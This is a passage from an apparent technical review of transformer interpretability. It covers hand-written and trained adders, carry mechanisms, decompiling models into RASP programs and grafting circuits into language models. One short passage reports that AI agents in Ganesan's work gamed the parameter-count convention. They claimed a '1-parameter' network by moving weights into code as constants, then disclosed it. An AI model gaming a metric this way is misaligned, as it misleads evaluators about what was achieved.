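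The test task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Six RASP programs solved it, four by sorting the list and two by counting to detect duplicates. InterpBench's training method produced 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

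The method also separated two families of ordinary language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher, for unknown reasons.

The result for the six programs may make the method look better than it is, because training forced networks with the same program to have corresponding components. Two ordinary networks could run the same algorithm with less similar internal vectors. For the language models, making variants also required knowing which components lay outside the circuit, so someone had to find the circuit first. High congruity doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, so researchers still have to interpret one of the networks.

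## How do hand-written and trained transformers differ on the same task?

Hand-written and trained transformers have mostly been built for different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. One exception is adding two ten-digit numbers, the task in AdderBoard (2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos's contest for the smallest transformer that can do it. AdderBoard has separate leaderboards for weights found by a general-purpose training algorithm and weights written by hand. The contest grew out of a test in which two coding agents each had to train such a transformer. Claude Code's had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644.

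An entry must have at least one self-attention layer and write the answer one digit at a time. The code that feeds each digit back must be generic, so it can't pair up digits or pass carries. Entrants may choose the number format, for example by writing the lowest digit first. A network qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and qualifying networks are ranked by their number of distinct parameters. A value that appears in several matrices counts once, and fixed sine-wave position vectors don't count.

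In a copy of the leaderboards from spring 2026, the top hand-written network has 10 parameters and the top trained one has 62, both with 100% accuracy. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a smaller hand-written one, with 5. Ganesan gives the previous hand-written record as 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry is valid.

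A network can pass the 99% threshold without handling long chains of carries. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten on average. A network that worked out carries from only the three columns to the right would get about 99.7% of random sums right. With five columns, it would probably make no mistakes in 10,000 sums. The test also includes ten edge cases, which check the longest chains.

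### A hand-written adder without a carry

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains Litzenberger's 36-parameter entry. The model holds the whole sum as one number and writes out its digits from highest to lowest, without ever computing a carry.

The first layer computes each digit's place value. It uses ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Litzenberger sets the slope to $\ln 10$, so each extra step divides the weight by ten. One head attends only to the three markers (the start marker, "+" and "="), so the weight at a digit $k$ places after a marker is proportional to $10^{-k}$ and falls from digit to digit as place values do. The markers are 11 positions apart, so the previous marker's weight is negligible when the next number begins, and the scale restarts.

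Ordinary softmax would spoil this, because it makes the weights sum to one at any distance. Litzenberger uses a variant that adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

A constant of −30 in the scores makes the exponentials tiny compared with that 1, so the weights stay almost exactly proportional to them.

The first layer's gated MLP then multiplies each digit by its power of ten, with digits after the "=" counted as negative. The second layer's head attends equally to every position, and its average is proportional to the part of the sum that the network has not yet written. Another first-layer head supplies $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of positions, and the network multiplies the candidate digits by $1/N$ before comparing them with the average. This avoids having to multiply the average by $N$ to get a total, which the network can't easily do.

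If $R$ is the remaining amount and $P$ the current place value, the network picks the digit $d$ that minimises

$$\left|\frac{R}{P}-\left(d+\tfrac12\right)\right|$$

The ½ makes it round down. For 47 + 85, with only two-digit inputs, the answer develops like this:

| Remaining | Place value | Ratio | Closest $d+\frac12$ | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 100 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3 |
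| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2 |

The last digit needs an adjustment because the ratio is a whole number and two candidates tie.

Like other single-number codes, this one is limited by precision. The sum needs 11 decimal digits, too many for a 32-bit float, so the network uses 64-bit numbers. Litzenberger doubts that training could find this solution, partly because hardly anyone trains in 64-bit precision and partly because the very large logits would make training unstable.

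### Five parameters and a clock

Ganesan's network has one layer and two heads, and outputs the ones digit first. An AI agent designed it and set the weights in eight minutes for $1.05. The network got all 10,010 test sums right with each of three random seeds.

The network treats a digit as an angle, with $\omega=2\pi/10$, or 36°, per unit. One head averages the two digits $a$ and $b$ of the current column, and a factor of 2 turns the average into their sum. With $c$ for the incoming carry, the logit for digit $k$ is

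$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b+c-k)\big)$$

This is largest when $k$ equals $a+b+c$ or differs from it by 10, so the network drops the tens digit without a rule for doing so.

The carry comes from the column before. Let $s$ be the sum of its two input digits and $o$ the digit the network wrote there. If $c'$ is the carry that entered that column, then $s+c'=o+10c$, and so

$$s-o=10c-c'$$

This difference is 9 or 10 if there is a carry and 0 or −1 if there isn't. The second head averages three tokens, counting $o$ as negative, which gives a third of the difference. A steep sigmoid with its threshold at 1.5 turns the result into almost exactly 1 or 0.

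For 47 + 85, the first column gives 7 + 5 = 12, and the cosine picks 2. In the second column, the carry head computes (12 − 2)/3 ≈ 3.3, which is above the threshold, so the network adds a carry to get 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and writes 3. In the third, (12 − 3)/3 = 3 gives another carry, and the network writes 1. The answer is the output digits read backwards, 132.

The five parameters are the sharpness of the attention, the steepness and threshold of the sigmoid, the factor of 2, and $\omega$. The carry is a true-or-false value like the flag in the three-bit adder, but no later layer or token reads it. The network recomputes it at each step from the digits in the text.

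### What 57 trained parameters do

Zarechnev's network has one layer with one attention head and two MLP neurons. Its residual stream has five coordinates, two for the digit and three for the position. The ten digits lie at 7.7° intervals on an arc, so 0 and 9 are only 69.3° apart. The two inputs and the answer share the same ten position vectors, so digits in the same column have the same position coordinates. The attention head's queries and keys use only these coordinates, so they don't distinguish between digits in the same column. Its values use only the digit coordinates.

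Queries and keys also share one matrix. On its own, this would make attention symmetrical, so the score between any two positions would be the same in both directions. One learned angle rotates the queries by 28° relative to the keys, which breaks the symmetry. The two neurons then detect carries. With only one neuron, the network got just 60% of digits right. Because an arc doesn't close into a circle, 12 doesn't wrap around to 2 by itself, and the neurons presumably help with that too.

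Zarechnev describes the carry mechanism in two ways. According to the introduction to *MicroAdder*, the network looks ahead through the lower input digits. According to a later section, the 57-parameter version passes carries on through digits it has already written, because weight sharing made one matrix do three jobs. The second account is plausible, since the answer starts with the lowest digit and Ganesan's formula shows that the previous column is enough to determine the carry. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle which account is right, but one could change a digit already written and see whether the next one changes accordingly.

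Training found this solution only with suitable data. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so Zarechnev began with 80% carry-heavy examples and phased them out on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter version then learned the task from all three random starts, while a 75-parameter version trained on an earlier schedule had learned it from about one start in ten.

People and their coding assistants also designed much of what surrounds the trained weights. Zarechnev went from 242 parameters to 57 in twelve steps, often by looking for regularities in one trained version and building them into the next. For example, after training placed the positions close to a regular circle, the next version fixed them on one. The rotation angle came from a hand-written entry. The trained network therefore doesn't test what gradient descent would find without such help.

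### Shared tricks and unreliable counts

Entries on the hand-written and trained leaderboards use many of the same tricks. They generate all ten digit vectors from a few numbers, as points on a circle, an arc or a parabola, and reuse those vectors to read out the answer. They give matching columns matching position codes, and they reuse matrices where they can. This is weak evidence that people and gradient descent arrive at the same solutions, because the contest rewards these tricks in both categories.

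Parameter counts depend heavily on which numbers are counted. Litzenberger's design has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight counts and 36 if identity mappings are excluded. He estimates about 12 for a version with other position schemes and embeddings left out of the count. The code, *TinyAdder*, also includes a 9-parameter version that generates series of numbers with a counting function and reuses values heavily. Paradigm's separate contest on the same task also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers (*About the Addition Competition*).

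Ganesan's agents exploited the counting convention. In the session after the 5-parameter result, they produced a "1-parameter" network in two and a half minutes by moving the other four weights into the program code as constants, which left the arithmetic unchanged. They disclosed this in their final message, and a stricter count put the number back at 5.

A network with few parameters can also require a long description. The five parameters in Ganesan's network work only with a particular input layout, a position code with a period of 11 and a carefully chosen formula for the gate, none of which count as parameters. Someone trying to understand a network might prefer a larger one in which these choices are explicit.

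Zarechnev uses the parameter counts to measure a "discoverability gap", the extra parameters needed when a solution has to be found by gradient descent. The trained network, with 57 parameters, is 1.43 times as large as a hand-written network with 40 parameters and 11 times as large as Ganesan's. The ratio is a poor measure of how hard addition is to learn, because it changes with the choice of hand-written network even when the trained network stays the same.

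### Rotations and number helices

The cosine in Ganesan's readout has a precedent in trained networks. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) recounts this work and notes that another group soon found a different method, called "Pizza", in some networks trained on the same task.

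Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the clock method in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number was a single token. They found that the models' internal vectors for a number $a$ lie close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

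The circle with period 10 encodes the number's last digit, the circle with period 2 encodes whether the number is even, and the line encodes its size.

One test of whether GPT-J uses this structure was to run it on an addition problem with the wrong first number, then patch in the helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for patching in the model's full internal vector. Nine directions from principal component analysis, the same number as in the helix, raised it by up to 6.1, and a polynomial by only 3.1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into the answer.

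This is good evidence about how these models store numbers, but weaker evidence about how they add. Finding a helix for the sum doesn't explain how the MLPs produce it, and the Pizza networks show that circles don't imply one particular method. The helix also did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including integer division, so the vectors probably contain more than a helix.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers and reported a related split. One path estimates the sum's rough size, another computes its last digit exactly, and the model combines the two. Neither study found anything like a carry flag, but a model that reads whole numbers as single tokens doesn't need to pass a carry from one written digit to the next.

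### Carries as continuous quantities

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a language model that reads and writes single digits. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, starting with the highest digit of the answer, so it had to anticipate carries from columns it had not yet written. They compare its behaviour with a quantity they call the carry potential. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, it is

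$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

and the carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so $\Phi=1.4+0.11=1.51$ and the carry is 1.

This is nearly Litzenberger's running sum, but trained weights compute it much less precisely. Wen and colleagues treat the error as random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. This predicts that the model will almost never get the carry wrong at $\Phi=1.5$, but will get it wrong about 2% of the time at 0.9 and about 42% at 0.99. The measured off-by-one errors do cluster where $\Phi$ is near a whole number, and the predicted curve explains about 80% of the variation.

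The error pattern is the strongest part of the argument. Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer vectors from the average for one digit towards the average for the next, and the output changed to match. Cases near a boundary flipped more easily. But almost any push towards another digit's average should favour that digit so late in the network, so this result doesn't show that earlier layers compute $\Phi$.

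Multiplication provides better causal evidence for a stored carry. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. Carries go up to 30, so a true-or-false flag can't represent them. Just before each digit of the answer, the residual stream holds the incoming carry as an angle on a ring.

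Satariyan and colleagues then replaced the vector at that position with one from another problem that had a different carry but, in most cases, the same column sum. When they did this after the fifth of six layers, the digit in one middle column changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. The position behaves much like a register, because changing its contents changes the later calculation. But the value is stored as an angle instead of a row of bits, and because the column sums mostly matched, the position might hold the column's total instead of the carry alone. The results were less clear for other columns, where the carry first appeared next to a neighbouring digit.

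### Task, format or gradient descent?

The task determines only what information a network needs, namely the digits of each column and whether a carry arrives. The number format seems to have more influence than the task on how the network represents that information.

| Network | Weights | First digit written | Form of the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litzenberger | hand-written | highest | part of a running sum |
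| Qwen3-4B | trained | highest | apparently part of a weighted sum |
| Ganesan | set by an AI agent | lowest | recomputed from the last digit |
| Zarechnev | trained | lowest | probably recomputed from the last digit |

In these four cases, the order of the digits predicts the method better than whether the weights were hand-written or trained. A network that starts with the lowest digit can infer each carry from what it has just written, while one that starts with the highest has to take all the lower columns into account at once. However, four networks are a small sample, and Zarechnev's mechanism is uncertain.

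Satariyan and colleagues tested the format directly by training networks to multiply with and without spaces between digits. The best of three runs with spaces got 89% of products right, while the only run without spaces got 1%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because all three runs with spaces reached at least 78%. The researchers suspect that the space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one.

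Format also affects how the work is divided. Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* handles each digit in a separate stream, somewhat as a builder would give each digit its own register. But it uses different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits, whereas a builder would normally write one rule and repeat it. Quirke and Barez attribute part of the network's behaviour to the question's layout. The network could begin calculating while reading the question, but it starts later.

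Still, format can't explain every difference. A binary format should favour flags and logic, but *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network, trained to add 8-bit numbers, that did something else. It was expected to use its neurons as logic gates, but it weighted the bits by powers of two and merged them into continuous values. This is a single case, and the network was not a transformer, but the result suggests that gradient descent tends to produce a weighted sum rather than logic even when the input is already in bits.

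That preference isn't unique to training, since Litzenberger also chose a weighted sum. A weighted sum needs few weights, and each can improve gradually, whereas a chain of exact logic steps is of little use until every step works. Trained networks differ most from the hand-built computers in exactness. Qwen3-4B and the multiplication networks make mostly off-by-one mistakes, as one would expect without the rounding steps that builders add.

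## Can a trained transformer be read back as a short program?

A transformer trained on short inputs sometimes keeps working on much longer ones. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a model to count from one number to another, so that after "2 5" it writes "2 3 4 5". They trained it on sequences of length up to 50, but it counted almost perfectly in sequences of length 100. The model had presumably learned something like an algorithm, which raises the question of whether we could recover it from the weights.

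### The length-generalisation conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a decoder transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution is simple, in the sense that someone can write it in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts what programs can do with positions.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

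Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. For counting, the program finds the two endpoints, looks at the last number written, and either adds 1 or stops, which works at any length. For ordinary addition and parity, they could not write a simple program, and models generalised badly. When they changed the input format and added intermediate steps so that a simple program existed, the models generalised much better. They call the conjecture "phenomenological" because they use it to predict which tasks a model will generalise on and don't claim that the trained weights resemble compiled ones.

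*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a short program may exist without being easy to learn, because a large transformer with random initial weights probably mixes many computations chaotically. However, being able to express a task is clearly too weak a criterion for predicting whether a transformer will generalise on it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers can in principle express all of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, yet generalise on only some of them.

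*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each context length $n$, the learner considers all transformers that are correct on inputs up to length $n/2$ and picks one with nearly the lowest penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions. If one solution works at all lengths and uses positions only in local or periodic ways, the chosen transformer is correct up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough. Tasks with a program in C-RASP, the counting language described earlier, have such a solution. The proof works because a limit on the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from.

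The theorem's learner is not gradient descent, and the theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be. For C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* describes a case where this matters. Suppose a model has to recognise strings with an even number of a's and at most $k$ a's. A C-RASP program exists for every $k$, so the theory predicts generalisation, but trained models fail even at $k=50$. The proposed explanation is that the program gets longer as $k$ grows, and the number of training strings sufficient to guarantee success grows exponentially with $k$. If the model only has to check for at least $k$ a's, that number grows polynomially, and trained models generalise much better. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the parity task needs exponentially many examples, but they correctly predict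 which task is harder for trained models.

### Rewriting weights as a program

All this evidence comes from the models' answers, and a model could answer correctly without running the short program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, from February 2026, Huang and colleagues therefore extracted programs from the weights of ordinary trained transformers. Their target language, D-RASP, differs from the original RASP in using softmax attention, so it can express any attention pattern a transformer can produce.

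The translation starts from the input. Let $t_i$ be a one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ one for the position itself. With embedding matrices $E$ and $P$, the residual stream starts as $x_i=Et_i+Pp_i$. If $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit of a first-layer head, its attention score splits into four parts:

$$x_i^\top Mx_j=t_i^\top(E^\top ME)\,t_j+t_i^\top(E^\top MP)\,p_j+p_i^\top(P^\top ME)\,t_j+p_i^\top(P^\top MP)\,p_j$$

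Each matrix in brackets is a table with readable labels and becomes a *select* line in the program. The first, for example, gives the score between every pair of tokens. The head's output becomes two variables, the average of the tokens it attends to and the average of their positions. Rotating the residual stream changes $E$, $P$ and $M$ but not the products in brackets, so it doesn't matter that the stream's coordinates have no fixed meaning.

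The same method works for later layers, but the program grows quickly. Each head adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, so with four heads, $v$ variables become $5v$. Where possible, Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into functions of single variables, which doubles the number of variables. The two initial variables therefore become 20 after one layer, 200 after two, and 20,000 after four. Each head also needs a *select* line for every pair of variables, so each extra layer makes the program about 100 times longer. With four heads per layer, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

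The translation is exact only if layer normalisation is linear, so Huang and colleagues fix its scaling factor, which normally depends on the vector. If this changes the model's answers too much, decompilation fails.

### From 16 million lines to three

Most of the lines hardly affect the output. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable gate to each part. The gate either keeps the part or replaces it with a constant. They train the gates to minimise the difference from the original model's output plus a penalty for every part kept. They prune large groups of lines first, so they never have to write out the full program.

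They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLP functions with simple ones from a library. For example, the matrix "k == q" selects positions where the key equals the query, and "k == q−1" selects the previous position. If nothing in the library works, they simplify the matrix to sparse whole numbers or inspect it by eye. A program counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answers as the model at every position scored during training.

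Two programs for finding the most frequent token in a string, one with 56 lines and the other with 16 million, both shrank to three lines. The three-line program averages all tokens with equal weight, uses the averages as logits, and applies softmax.

A program for copying a list without repetitions is slightly longer. Suppose the list is "14 23 6" and the model has just copied the 14:

| Operation | Result |
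|---|---|
| select the position before each position | 23 selects 14, and 6 selects 23 |
| aggregate the tokens there into a1 | a1 is 14 at the 23, and 23 at the 6 |
| select positions where a1 equals the current token | the copied 14 selects the 23 |
| aggregate the tokens there into a2 | a2 is 23 |
| use a2 as logits | the model writes 23 |

A constant then favours the end marker if no other token has a high logit. The first two operations form a previous-token head and the next two form an induction head, as in the hand-built model at the start. The library already contained both matrices that this program needs, which made the program easier to find, but gradient descent had produced the mechanism without the library.

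The recovered program for sorting has only one attention operation. The head attends from the last number written mostly to slightly larger numbers, and an MLP picks the strongest candidate. When no larger number is left, attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to predict the end marker.

### Which models turn into programs?

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers, up to four heads per layer, and streams of 16, 64 or 256 coordinates. The training inputs had at most 50 tokens and the test inputs up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best.

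| | Generalised, decompiled | Generalised, not decompiled | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The five formal languages in the middle column failed because those models needed the original layer normalisation.

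The contrast also appears within a single model during training. After 1,400 steps, the model for copying without repetitions was 99.9% accurate on inputs up to the training length but 81% accurate on the longest test inputs, and it couldn't be decompiled. By the end of training, it was 99.1% accurate on the longest inputs and could be decompiled.

The test explains part of the contrast between models that generalised and models that didn't, but not all of it. It was harder for models that didn't generalise, because a program had to reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs too. Huang and colleagues retested six models that were almost perfect at training length and poor beyond it, comparing answers only up to length 50. Three became decompilable and three still didn't. Some models also could be decompiled despite generalising poorly. Of ten models trained to find the majority in each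 of three interleaved bit strings, two could be decompiled, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

### Training a model that converts to code

Researchers can restrict the transformer architecture so that every trained model corresponds to a program, instead of decompiling an ordinary transformer. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) divide the residual stream into separate one-hot variables, as Tracr does. Each head learns which variable to read for its queries, which for its keys and which for its values, and writes its output to a new variable. It also learns one matching key for each possible query, and attends to the nearest position with that key. MLPs are lookup tables with two inputs, and special heads count matches.

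All-or-nothing choices have no useful gradient, so during training each choice is a mixture of the alternatives. A falling "temperature" gradually concentrates the mixture on one option. At the end, the option with the largest weight replaces each mixture, which turns the model into a Python program. On a small recall task, this method produced an induction head with perfect accuracy.

The constraints greatly reduced accuracy on harder tasks. Standard transformers did better on most algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, since they could often write a perfect program that met the constraints but training didn't find it. When labelling names in news articles, however, their model had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

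The reported accuracies also looked better than they were, because they counted individual tokens. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, counted complete answers:

| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers | Correct answers after changes to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |
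| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |

The changes in the last column included different training examples, more data and often larger models, and for ranking the test set changed too, so the gains have no single cause.

Making a model's choices discrete can itself reduce accuracy. Partway through training, one addition model got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from the same weights got only 14.2%. Further training with sharper choices ended at 56.1%, so the mixtures had given the model accuracy that no discrete program in that run could match.

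Code also makes some errors easy to find. One program that counted how often each symbol occurs scored 100% on its test set but output 6 for seven 4s in a row. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no output label for 7, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, which then handled all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. The ranking programs were much harder to understand. Each had more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but couldn't recover the whole algorithm.

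Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aim for shorter programs with a "Discrete Transformer", whose stream is a list of plain numbers. Each head copies a number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. After training, they test whether a head always looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a window. For each MLP, a search program looks for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. For the parity of the last two bits, the result simplifies to

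$$y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$$

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, but were only 67% accurate on division by three and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. Zhang and colleagues had also left out tasks whose rules their search program couldn't express. The design also limits what the model can compute efficiently. Each head reads only one position, so combining information from the whole input can take more layers as the input grows.

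### A trained model with addressable memory

Transformers trained without such constraints can still develop something like the memory a person would build by hand. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained an ordinary 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters to read short programs, each with 16 assignments and a query. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the answer to a query about z is 8. The model has to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones.

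| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| up to 800 | about 12% | outputs digits, almost at random |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | usually returns the digit from line 1 or 2 |
| from 34,000 | 99%, later over 99.9% | follows the chain |

The second strategy works surprisingly well because the digit at the start of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program.

To trace how the final model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues ran it again with a different digit for b. They patched the residual stream from that run into the original run, one layer and position at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new digit. In the example, the digit's effect moved from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the query. Most of these moves happened in layers 6 to 9. Patching single heads showed that one head in layer 8 handled both the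 second and third steps, so the model apparently stores values in a similar format at each step.

Wu and colleagues also found separate directions in the stream for variable names and digits. They patched only these directions, 26 for names and 10 for digits, and the answer changed as predicted in 87% of cases for names and 92% for digits. This is good evidence that a position stores a name and a value separately, much as a hand-built memory record stores an address and its contents. The counts match the numbers of letters and digits, which suggests one-hot fields rather than binary registers, but the match may come from the method, because Wu and colleagues chose the directions with classifiers for exactly those categories.

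The memory is less general than a computer's. Each step along the chain uses later layers than the one before, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can follow this way. The model also does not seem to track the program's complete state.

### Does the model run the program that fits?

A three-line program that follows the chain of assignments would give the same answer as Wu and colleagues' model on more than 99.9% of test programs, but it would not accurately describe how the model works. When the answer is on line 1, the model's first layer often sends the digit straight to the last token. The model learned this shortcut in the second stage of training and kept it to the end, and the chain-following mechanism overrides it only when necessary. Comparing outputs could not have revealed the shortcut, because both routes give the same answer.

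Huang and colleagues have stronger evidence than matching outputs, because their programs start as exact translations of the weights, apart from layer normalisation. The later steps weaken the connection between the program and the weights. Pruning shows that the remaining parts are enough to produce the output, but not that the model relies only on them. Splitting an MLP involves training its replacements to reproduce the model's outputs. The 90% threshold also allows a program to disagree with the model on up to one input in ten.

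Several programs can also fit equally well. For two bits $x$ and $y$, the formulas $x+y-2xy$, $|x-y|$ and $(x-y)^2$ all give the parity, so symbolic regression on bits alone can't identify which one the network computes. Setting both values to ½ inside the network would distinguish the first formula, which gives ½, from the other two, which give 0. But such values never occur in the network in normal use, so its response might not be very informative.

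Zhang and colleagues deliberately made models learn different programs for the same task. Their model usually found the larger of two numbers with an MLP. When they removed the MLPs, it learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. For the motion of a spring, it usually learned $y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$. When they hid the last two outputs, it learned $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$, which follows from using the first rule to replace $y_{t-1}$. The two programs in each pair give identical answers but depend on different components or earlier values, so patching those can show which program a network runs.

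Different training runs can also produce different programs, so a program recovered from one network doesn't necessarily describe another trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task from different random starting points. On the task of finding the most frequent token, all ten gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different arrangements of components. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, seven decompiled models gave four different programs.

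These are all small models, each trained on one task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a short RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They consider it plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they haven't yet tried their method on one.

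## What must change to put a hand-built circuit inside a language model?

A builder can try to add a short program to a language model instead of searching for one inside it. Copying textbook weights into a pretrained model doesn't work, because those weights depend on simplifications that current models don't make.

| Textbook construction | Current language model | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| no normalisation, or a stream of ±1s that it leaves unchanged | RMSNorm before each attention and MLP step | every register arrives multiplied by an unknown factor |
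| neurons with constants | gated MLPs without constants | no fixed thresholds |
| position vectors in the stream | rotary encoding, or recurrent layers in place of attention | no positions to match |
| exact arithmetic | 16-bit numbers | many whole numbers above 256 get rounded |
| empty stream | a stream full of learned features | no room for registers |

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, from November 2026, the independent researcher Tanmay Sah deals with all five problems and adds an arithmetic circuit to two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah calls the method "circuit grafting". A compiler computes the new weights from formulas, without gradient descent or example problems. It needs only the typical size of the stream at each layer, and an estimate from the model's weights is enough.

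### Registers that change size

RMSNorm leaves Brösamle's stream of ±1s unchanged. In a pretrained model, RMSNorm divides by a root mean square that depends mostly on the model's own features, so the factor $\lambda$ that multiplies a register varies more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. A register that holds 7 might reach one MLP as 0.07 and another as 17.5.

A coordinate that always holds 1 is no substitute for the missing constants here, because normalisation rescales it too. If a gated neuron's two dot products are $a$ and $b$, it outputs $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)=a/(1+e^{-a})$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since $|\mathrm{SiLU}(a)|\le|a|$,

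$$|\mathrm{SiLU}(\lambda a)\,\lambda b|\le\lambda^2|ab|$$

A threshold should output 1 whenever its condition holds, but this output shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ does. More neurons in the same layer don't help, because the same bound applies to each one. For a single neuron with positive $a$, a 250-fold change in $\lambda$ changes the output at least 62,500-fold. The proof covers arbitrarily small $\lambda$. It doesn't rule out a one-layer threshold over a limited range of $\lambda$, but the weights would have to be very large.

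Sah's solution is to store a reference value $r$ alongside each value $x$. Normalisation multiplies both by $\lambda$, so the ratio $x/r$ stays the same. To compute the ratio, an MLP uses a bank of neurons with weights $\alpha_k=e^{0.55k}$, each about 1.73 times the one before. With $t=\alpha_k\lambda r$, neuron $k$ outputs

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(-\alpha_k\lambda r)\,(-\alpha_k\lambda x)=\frac{x}{r}\cdot\frac{t^2}{1+e^t}$$

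The last fraction is tiny when $t$ is very small or very large, so about six neurons supply nearly all of the total. If $\lambda$ grows by a factor of 1.73, each neuron contributes what its neighbour did before, and the total doesn't change. The fractions always add up to about 1.495, to within seven parts per million, so dividing by this number gives $x/r$. Covering a 250-fold range of $\lambda$ takes only about ten more neurons than a fixed $\lambda$ would.

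Testing whether a value exceeds a threshold takes two layers. The first computes $s\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s)$, where $s$ is proportional to the difference between the value and the threshold. The result is a positive number of unknown size if the value is above the threshold, and practically zero otherwise. The second layer divides this number by itself. The output is 1 if the number is positive, and 0 if it is near zero, because every $t$ is then tiny. When Sah replaced the bank with a single calibrated scale, arithmetic accuracy fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

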